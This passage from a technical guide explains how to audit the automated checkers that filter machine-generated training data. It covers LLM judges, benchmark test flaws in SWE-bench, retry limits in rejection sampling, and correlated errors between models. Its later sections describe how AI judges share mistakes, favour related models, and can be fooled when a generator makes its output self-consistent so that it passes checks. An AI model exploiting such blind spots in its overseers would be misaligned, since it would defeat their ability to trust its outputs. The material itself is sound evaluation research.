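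Splitting the results by difficulty makes the samples even smaller. Of the 100 accepted invoices in the company's audit, about 16 would be poor scans, and about 13 of those would be wrong, which gives an interval of 54% to 96% for the error rate. Among the 84 clean scans, about 6 would be wrong, with an interval of 3% to 15%. The audit is large enough to show that the error rate is far higher for poor scans, but too small to estimate the difference precisely. A company that cares about poor scans should draw a separate sample of them.

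The team also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the checker. For SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real software projects, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) had developers estimate how long each fix would take. For invoices, scan resolution would work.

### Passing or failing a whole batch

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a batch is good enough to train on, not its error rate. Manufacturers make the same decision about deliveries of parts using *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks a random sample and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. The ISO 2859 series of standards provides tables of sample sizes and defect limits, with rules for tightening inspection after batches fail.

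A plan starts from two error rates and the risk of a wrong decision at each. Suppose the company wants to accept batches with 2% of readings wrong and reject batches with 8% wrong. It allows a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 2% wrong (the *producer's risk*) and a 10% chance of accepting one with 8% wrong (the *consumer's risk*). For a large batch, the smallest plan that meets both conditions requires judging 98 readings and accepting the batch if at most 4 are wrong. The company's present data, with 19% of readings wrong, would almost never pass. A reviewer would typically find the fifth error, enough to reject the batch, after about 26 readings.

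Klie and colleagues adapted the method to batches of labelled data and found that it could need up to 50% fewer judgements than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. Part of the reduction comes from *double sampling*, in which inspectors decide clear cases from a small first sample and draw a second only for borderline batches. Klie and colleagues still advise inspecting the first sample in full, because it gives a rough estimate of the error rate without further sampling.

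The guarantee holds for only one test per batch. If a team redraws the sample whenever a batch fails, a batch with 8% errors has a 27% chance of passing within three tries. The share of accepted batches that are bad can also be much higher than the 10% consumer's risk. If nine batches in ten had 8% errors and the tenth had 2%, nearly half of the accepted batches would be bad. Precision falls sharply on poor scans for the same reason.

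### Correcting the acceptance rate

Once a team knows the checker's error rates, it can work out how many outputs are correct from the number the checker accepts. The observed acceptance rate *a* is the denominator of the earlier precision formula:

*a* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for *p*, the share of outputs that are correct, gives

*p* = (*a* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Epidemiologists know this as the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The invoice checker accepted 36.35% of readings, so

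*p* = (0.3635 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.31

which matches the 310 correct readings in the first pass. Reporting the raw 36% as the generator's accuracy would have overstated it by five points.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. On poor scans, the checker accepts 11.7% of readings, and the formula gives the right answer of 2% when *F* is 10%. If an audit had put *F* at 8%, the answer would be 4.3%. With *F* at 12%, it would be −0.4%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports this failure on real data. One of its catalogues had only three human labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

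The denominator *T* − *F* shows how well the checker separates correct outputs from wrong ones. When it is small, the formula magnifies every error in *a*, *T* and *F*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the audit. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 30% of answers overall, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 labelled items for each of the two conditions it compared. The correction shrank the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval included zero, so the corrected result was inconclusive.

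### Combining human and machine labels

The other way to combine the two kinds of label is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for scientific research in general. It averages the machine labels over a large set, then corrects that average by the average gap between human and machine labels on a small random set.

Suppose people judge the readings of 100 invoices chosen at random from the 1,000 and find 33 correct. The checker accepted 38 of the same 100 readings and 36% of the other 900. The estimated share of correct readings is 36% + (33% − 38%) = 31%. The human labels alone would have given 33%. The estimate is lower because the checker accepted a larger share of the 100 readings than of the rest, which suggests that those 100 invoices happened to be slightly easier.

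The estimate is right on average however bad the checker is, because the second term measures the checker's bias. A good checker makes the estimate more precise. At the invoice reader's expected rates, 100 human labels alone give an interval of about ±9 points. Adding the checker's verdicts on the other 900 narrows this to about ±6 points, roughly what 200 human labels alone would give.

A useless checker would only add noise. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the noise:

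estimate = λ × (machine average on the large set) + average of (human − λ × machine) on the small set

When the machine labels carry no information, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *PPI++* reports that the tuned version is "essentially never worse" than using the human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs being measured. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse an old audit, even if the generator now gets more or fewer tasks right, as long as *T* and *F* have not changed, which is not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues simulated cases where the audited set was easier or harder than the set they wanted to measure, and found that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct while the prediction-powered estimate became biased.

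Neither method is always worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. They found none accurate enough for corrected machine labels to beat the same number of human labels used directly.

### Audits that start from failures

The tests in a programming benchmark are also checkers, and they have had some of the most thorough audits. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. Three people reviewed each problem, and OpenAI dropped the problem if any reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

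Removing every problem that any of three reviewers flags is a sensible way to clean a data set, but it overstates the fault rate. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound problems, independently of the others, the three together would remove about 27% of them. An audit that aims to estimate the fault rate should resolve disagreements between reviewers instead.

Faults remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test imported a function by a name that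 the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required features that the description left out.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. The rate for the whole set would be 16% if the other 362 problems were all sound, and 89% if they were all faulty. The audit can't narrow that range, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails.

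A sample of failures also rarely reveals that a test is too lenient, because the wrong solutions pass. If the invoice company looked only at rejected readings, it would find the discounted invoices that its sum check wrongly rejects, but it would miss accepted readings with the wrong date, which are more harmful in training data.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. They identified 249 tasks as broken, or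 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the estimate assumes that the filter missed very few broken ones. If a tenth of the other 445 tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have tested this assumption. Finding no faults in a sample of a hundred would have put the rate among the 445 below 3%. Mixing the sample in with the flagged tasks would also have kept the reviewers from expecting a fault every time.

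An earlier audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, did use a random sample of 100 tasks and often found tests that barely checked the required feature. In OpenAI's audit, this was the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Automated reviewers seem to overlook lenient tests easily, which is a reason to have people judge accepted outputs as well as rejected ones.

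### When an audit expires

An audit measures how a checker performs on one generator's outputs. A different generator makes different mistakes and may phrase correct answers in ways the checker doesn't recognise. A stronger generator's wrong answers may be harder to spot.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a checker's error rate can differ between the models it checks. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the same multiple-choice questions. A larger model, Mistral Large, read only their reasoning, with the final answers removed, and judged whether those answers were correct. On biology questions, it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

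Fiedler then imitated a team that had measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and reused them for Gemma. Gemma was the better model by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction moved the estimate further from the truth, and the interval didn't reflect this error because it allowed for a small sample but not for an audit of the wrong model.

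In mathematics, the judge treated the two models more evenly, and the difference in *T* − *F* between them was not statistically clear. The reused audit still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were nearly level. Fiedler therefore treats a small measured difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing an audit. Prediction-powered inference, using labels from each model's own answers, closely estimated the true gap between the models in mathematics. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

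Error rates measured on one kind of data are still often applied to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to count similar comments in peer reviews. It measured the model's error rates on a set built around AI-written reviews and applied them to pairs of human-written ones. The paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as "plausible but untested".

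If the team replaces the checker, it can reuse the human labels, because whether an output is correct doesn't depend on the checker. The team runs the new checker on the same labelled outputs and recalculates the error rates. It needs new labels if the generator changes or if the tasks change, such as when a new supplier's invoices use an unfamiliar layout. In a training loop, the generator changes every round, so the team needs new labels each time.

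The repeat audit can be smaller if its only purpose is to detect a large change. Suppose the company judges about 160 random readings from its retrained model and finds 50 correct ones. It could order a full audit if the sum check had rejected 8 or more of those 50. If the check still accepted 95% of correct readings, a full audit would be ordered 0.3% of the time. If that rate had fallen to 75%, as low as the judge's rate for Gemma, a full audit would be ordered about 95% of the time.

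## Repeating generation until an output passes

The invoice checker rejects about 636 of the 1,000 readings on the first pass. Rerunning the model on those invoices takes only computing time, and the model may correctly read an amount it misread the first time. Many pipelines therefore rerun the model until an output passes. Each new attempt is another chance for either a correct reading or a wrong one to pass and enter the data set.

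### The training procedure

A retry is useful only if the generator can produce a different output. A language model picks each word with some randomness, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable word, so a retry would produce the same output.

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* turns repeated attempts into training data in four steps:

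1. The generator attempts each task a fixed number of times.
2. The checker discards the attempts that fail, usually because the final answer doesn't match the reference answer.
3. The pipeline removes attempts that are too similar to one another.
4. Engineers fine-tune a model on the rest (that is, they train an existing model further), often with the original human examples mixed in.

STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, was an early version of this. It was inspired by *expert iteration*, a 2017 method in which an apprentice program learns from a slower expert and then replaces it. STaR uses comparison with the known answer in place of the expert. The model makes one attempt at each question. If it fails, it tries again with the correct answer in its instructions as a hint, and the pipeline stores any reasoning that reaches the answer as though there had been no hint. Without this second try,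 the model learns nothing from its failures, so the loop stalls once it stops solving new questions. On a set of five-option common-sense questions, STaR raised a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. However, a matching answer after a hint is little evidence of good reasoning, because the model already had the answer.

The name comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They had Meta's LLaMA models attempt each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They dropped solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Training on the remaining solutions raised the smallest model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. It did not improve the accuracy of the largest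 model, which had 33 billion parameters and produced 89 correct solutions per problem, but fewer than three of them were distinct.

The method also needs a generator that sometimes succeeds. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a language model on two simple skills, then used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to teach tasks that combine those skills. Accuracy on the combined tasks rose from 16% to 72% for one version and fell from 2% to 0% for the other. The two versions had learned from differently formatted examples, so starting accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

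### The precision ceiling

The effect of retries on a single task follows from the checker's error rates. With *p*, *T* and *F* as before, let *a* = *pT* be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and let *s* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* be the chance that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the pipeline stops at the first acceptance. To store a correct output on attempt *k*, the checker must reject the first *k* − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1) × *a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives a geometric series:

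chance of storing a correct output = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision from the earlier formula and doesn't depend on *N*. The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts any output within *N* attempts, which rises towards 1 as *N* grows. Retries therefore raise a task's yield without changing its precision. For a clean scan, the chance of storing a correct reading is 57% after one attempt and 88% after three, but can never exceed 93%. For a poor scan, it is 2% after one attempt and 15% after twenty, and can never exceed 16%.

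Iyengar proves the formula for a system that draws *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The proof assigns each attempt a random arrival time, which shows that submitting a random accepted attempt and submitting the first one accepted are equally likely to succeed.

Iyengar's system has to answer a question, so submitting nothing counts as a failure just as a wrong answer does, and another attempt can't lower its score. A training pipeline, however, can leave a task out, and Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that wrong examples do more damage than missing ones. A retry limit that suits answering questions may therefore be too high for making training data.

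### Twenty attempts at each invoice

A fixed precision for each task doesn't mean a fixed precision for the data set. Suppose the company retries every rejected invoice, and assume for now that the attempts are independent:

| Retry limit | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Precision of readings accepted on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 364 | 295 | 69 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 534 | 414 | 120 | 78% | 70% |
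| 3 | 626 | 465 | 161 | 74% | 55% |
| 5 | 727 | 501 | 226 | 69% | 29% |
| 10 | 856 | 525 | 331 | 61% | 16% |
| 20 | 959 | 542 | 417 | 57% | 16% |

Yield rises from about 364 invoices to about 959, while precision falls from 81% to about 57%. Almost all the clean scans have passed by the fifth attempt. After that, nearly every reading the checker accepts comes from a poor scan, and five in six of those readings are wrong. The retries add 247 correct readings and 348 wrong ones. They also use computing time poorly, because 83% of the roughly 4,700 attempts go to poor scans.

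The company's logs would show only that the checker accepted 96% of the invoices instead of 36%, although its code had not changed.

Precision falls here because the pipeline keeps only one reading per invoice. If it ran all twenty attempts on every invoice and kept every accepted reading, precision would stay at 81%, but 84% of the data would come from clean scans. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) notes that rejection-sampling fine-tuning also favours easy questions. Removing duplicates would then lower precision, because all correct readings of an invoice are identical and would be reduced to one, while wrong readings can differ from each other and remain in the data. If no two wrong readings were alike, precision would drop to about 32%.

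### Why attempts are correlated

Although a language model generates each attempt independently, retrying solves fewer tasks than its average success rate suggests, because some tasks are harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

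Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, found a similar split with another model and another collection of problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. Harder problems usually drew a wider range of wrong answers. On some, however, the model repeatedly gave nearly the same wrong answer, which suggests a fixed misunderstanding that no amount of sampling would correct.

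Correlation can push the invoice results in either direction. The three cases below all produce the same first pass, with 364 acceptances and 81% precision, and differ only after twenty attempts:

| Assumption | Accepted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poor scans are equally hard, and each wrong reading has a fresh 10% chance of passing | 959 | 542 | 57% |
| The model reads a tenth of the poor scans correctly 20% of the time and the rest never | 945 | 502 | 53% |
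| The check accepts every wrong reading of one invoice in ten, and no wrong reading of the others | 693 | 624 | 90% |

In the last case, the model makes the same mistake on an invoice every time. The sum check accepts the reading on the first attempt if the mistake is taking the delivery date for the invoice date, and never accepts it if the mistake is dropping a line item. Retries then add few wrong readings, because those that can pass have already done so on the first attempt.

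A real pipeline will fall somewhere between these cases. The company can get some idea of where by watching whether the number of accepted invoices approaches 950 or levels off near 700, but it can't tell the first two cases apart without an audit.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

Iyengar builds on Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who had already stated in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit what retries can achieve. They collected solutions from models of varying strength to two public sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and each model made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval task. They used the exercises' original tests as the checker, and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine whether passing solutions were actually correct.

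The weaker a model was, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. For several models, a solution that passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o by retrying, even with unlimited computing power.

Stroebl and colleagues then tested how penalizing wrong acceptances changes the best retry limit. They shuffled each model's 200 attempts 1,000 times and followed each sequence to the first passing solution. A correct solution scored 1, no solution scored 0, and a wrong solution lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the setting. Computing time was not penalized. With a penalty of 4, the best retry limit was five or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

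Solutions accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard for the model. In a simplified version of the problem, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests catch three quarters of wrong solutions. The chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. The share of accepted solutions that are correct falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

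A limit of five attempts does not suit every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, wrong acceptances rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when wrong solutions did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The same calculation for the invoices gives a limit of three if a wrong reading does as much harm as a correct one does good. The limit falls to two if the harm is twice the good, and to one if it is four times the good. If it is eight times, the company shouldn't train on any readings the sum check accepts. Nobody knows the true ratio in advance, but a small training experiment with known wrong readings mixed in would give a rough estimate.

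Stroebl and colleagues hypothesize that weak generators with imperfect checkers will produce data too poor for training competitive reasoning models. They did not train any models to test this.

### Stronger generators and fixed tests

Iyengar measured the false acceptance rate for 17 models on HumanEval, again with the original tests as the checker and the larger suite as the standard for correctness. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by false acceptance rate as by accuracy. A likely explanation is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's often fail immediately.

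At first sight this contradicts the 2024 finding that passing solutions from *weaker* models are more often wrong. The two results use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the 2024 result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two rates, 1,000 programs from each would divide as follows:

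| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 950 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 22% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are twenty times as likely to pass the check, but it makes so few that a far smaller share of its accepted data is wrong.

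That advantage shrinks on tasks the strong model also finds hard. The earlier figure of 51% precision, for an invoice reader that gets 10% of poor scans right, assumed that the false acceptance rate stayed at 10%. If the better reader's mistakes were more plausible and that rate rose to 30%, precision would fall to 26%.

If a checker gives a score, a team can adjust the passing threshold for each generator to keep a larger model's wrong answers from passing more often. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is about what chance would produce. A pass-or-fail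 test has no threshold to reset, so a team using one would have to add harder tests.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pipelines that train models to reason store the whole solution, so a faulty route to a right answer enters the data too.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read models' solutions to competition problems step by step, looking for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions with correct answers. One model assumed three values of an unknown function and reached the right result. Another gave an answer with no intermediate calculation.

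Flawed solutions made up a larger share of those the answer key marked correct on harder problem sets, and were more common from general-purpose models than from models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of them than a general one with 70 billion. Drawing more attempts raised accuracy by both the answer key and the human standard, but the gap between the two remained. GPT-4o did not reliably detect the flawed solutions. The study did not cover models that reason at length before answering, which have since become common, so its rates may not apply to them.

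When guessing is easy, retrying lets through more correct answers with wrong reasoning. A model that picks at random among five options has a 99% chance of hitting the right one at least once in twenty attempts, and the reasoning attached to that attempt is worthless. Zelikman and colleagues tried more attempts at higher temperatures instead of hints. They got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than ones trained on single attempts. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became nonsense.

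Yuan and colleagues nevertheless made 100 attempts at a similar temperature and improved most of their models. They also checked the calculations inside each solution and started from models already trained on worked examples. Either difference could explain the better result. A pipeline that stores reasoning should check whatever steps it can.

### Checkers without false acceptances

All these limits apply only if the checker accepts some wrong outputs. If *F* is zero, then *s* equals *a*, the ceiling *a*/*s* is 1, and every accepted output is correct. False rejections only make the process slower. Stroebl and colleagues make this exception for proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs.

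A checker that still accepted 95% of correct invoice readings but rejected every wrong one would accept readings for about 659 invoices within twenty attempts at each. The sum check accepts 300 more readings in total but almost 120 fewer correct ones, because it often accepts a wrong reading before a correct one comes up, which ends the attempts at that invoice.

A valid proof of the wrong statement is still a wrong output, and unlimited attempts give the generator many chances to produce one. Even a very low false acceptance rate can become a problem over many attempts. If a generator can't solve a task at all, a checker that accepts one in a thousand wrong outputs has a 63% chance of accepting at least one within a thousand attempts.

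### Rules for retrying

The team should set a retry limit for each kind of task before generation starts. If the company allowed three attempts at each clean scan and sent the poor scans to people, the checker would accept 470 readings with a precision of 93%. Both yield and precision would be higher than on the first pass. The limit should also include attempts from earlier rounds. Otherwise, the count for a hard invoice will restart every time the company retrains the model.

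Each output should be stored with its attempt number. If an audit later shows that readings accepted after the third attempt are mostly wrong, the company can delete those and keep the rest. Rejected attempts are also worth keeping. Deng and colleagues trained models on text that joined selected wrong solutions to a correct one, with a short prompt to reconsider between them. With 100,000 examples, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by two to three points over training on correct solutions alone.

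Readings accepted only after many attempts need a separate audit. With a limit of twenty attempts, the sum check accepts about 231 readings on the sixth attempt or later, and only 18% of them are correct. A random audit of 100 accepted readings would include about 24 of these late acceptances. A sample of 50 drawn only from the late acceptances would typically contain 9 correct readings, giving an interval of roughly 9% to 31% for the group's accuracy, which is precise enough to justify discarding the group.

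When a task reaches the limit, the pipeline should set it aside, and a person should look at a sample of such tasks. Some are too hard. The 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined all failed on the same 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Others may be faulty. OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing and found flawed tests in most of them. Handing the task to a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that splitting the attempts between two models would add 5 percentage points to success on MATH if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

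## Checkers that share the generator's mistakes

Models tend to fail on the same problems, so giving a hard task to a second generator helps little. For the same reason, a second model used as a checker may misread a total just as the generator did, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

### When agreement is evidence

A checker's approval is evidence that an output is correct only if the checker would probably have rejected a wrong one. The ratio *T*/*F* measures the strength of this evidence, and is 9.5 for the sum check. A check that accepted 95% of both correct and wrong readings would have a ratio of 1, and its approval would give no information about whether a reading was correct.

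In self-confirming validation, *F* rises towards *T*. Suppose the invoice reader starts calculating the total on every poor scan from the line items it has read, but reads no more of those scans correctly. The sum check would accept all 500 readings instead of about 59, and precision on poor scans would fall from 16% to 2%. Anyone who looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that the reader had improved.

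Accepting an answer because the generator keeps giving it has a similar weakness, since some mistakes recur in every attempt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 students on a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

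The two models had similar overall accuracy, so the larger one's extra consistency did not reflect extra knowledge. Some of the consistency came from the order in which the options appeared. Agreement was still a weak positive signal in every setting Ding tested. It can help a team decide which answers to check first, but accepting every consistent answer would let in many wrong ones.

### Two checkers and one wrong output

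Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the false acceptance rates of two checkers, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors on wrong outputs. If *r* is 0, one checker's mistake says nothing about the other's. If *r* is 1, they make exactly the same mistakes. The chance that both accept the same wrong output is

joint false acceptance = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, which is *r* multiplied by the standard deviation of each checker's errors. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much of the overlap comes from each source.

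Suppose the invoice company adds a second checker with the same rates as the sum check and accepts only readings that pass both. With independent errors, both checkers accept 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of wrong readings. At *r* = 0.5, they accept 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. If their errors on correct readings are independent, both accept 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of those. For the 310 correct and 690 wrong readings of the first pass, this gives:

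| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision | Precision on poor scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum check alone | 295 | 69 | 81% | 16% |
| Two checkers, *r* = 0 | 280 | 7 | 98% | 65% |
| Two checkers, *r* = 0.5 | 280 | 38 | 88% | 25% |
| Two checkers, *r* = 1 | 280 | 69 | 80% | 16% |

A company that assumed independence would expect 7 wrong readings in its data and might get 38. In the last row, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed and rejects 15 correct readings.

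Two checkers' false acceptance rates alone don't determine how much their mistakes overlap. If one checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of wrong outputs when their errors are independent, but this could rise to 5% if the first checker accepts every wrong output that the second does.

The company can measure the overlap by running the second checker on the 19 wrong readings its audit already found among 100 accepted ones. The second checker would accept about 2 of them if errors were independent and about 10 if *r* = 0.5. Six or more acceptances would be strong evidence of shared errors, because independent errors would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

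### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. It includes only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

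Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the reason they choose the same wrong option doesn't matter for checking. Suppose a pipeline accepts an answer whenever a second model gives the same one. If the second model errs on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and repeats the generator's answer in 60% of those cases, the pipeline accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers.

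Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

When the team used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which shared many of its mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If a training loop keeps such a checker while the generator improves, the checker will reject more and more correct answers to hard questions.

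Judges with very different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models, which can reason before giving a verdict, with decision models, which only assign probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts. The comparison used 5,003 human-labelled judgements of material such as essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. When the decision model Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated those errors too.

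Some of these errors may be differences in standards, since Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the graded scales. Either way, adding a language model as a second judge would rarely have caught the problem.

### Judges that favour similar models

Similarity to the generator can also distort a judge's scores. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark, without an answer key, other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. They counted two models as similar if their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions overlapped more than the models' accuracy alone would explain.

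All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

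A generator can also pass on a judge's preferences through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that name for the inflated scores a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Two models are related if one was built from the other or from its outputs, or if both belong to the same family.

To measure the same-model case, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against each other on two public benchmarks. The leakage score shows how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge, relative to its average under both teachers. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher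 and 40% under the other scores 20%. The team averaged the scores of the two students in each pair:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero means only that the two judges gave similar verdicts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 might still both favour a style that people would not. Li and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the share of machine-generated data in the training set. A team that generates or filters data with one model should therefore avoid using that model, or a closely related one, to judge whether the retrained model has improved.

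### Choosing a checker from another model family

Taking the checker from a different company is an obvious remedy. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much it helps by having 15 openly available models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They used both the models' text answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. For two kinds of probe, they compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families:

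| Kind of probe | Pairing | Correlation of errors | Joint false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
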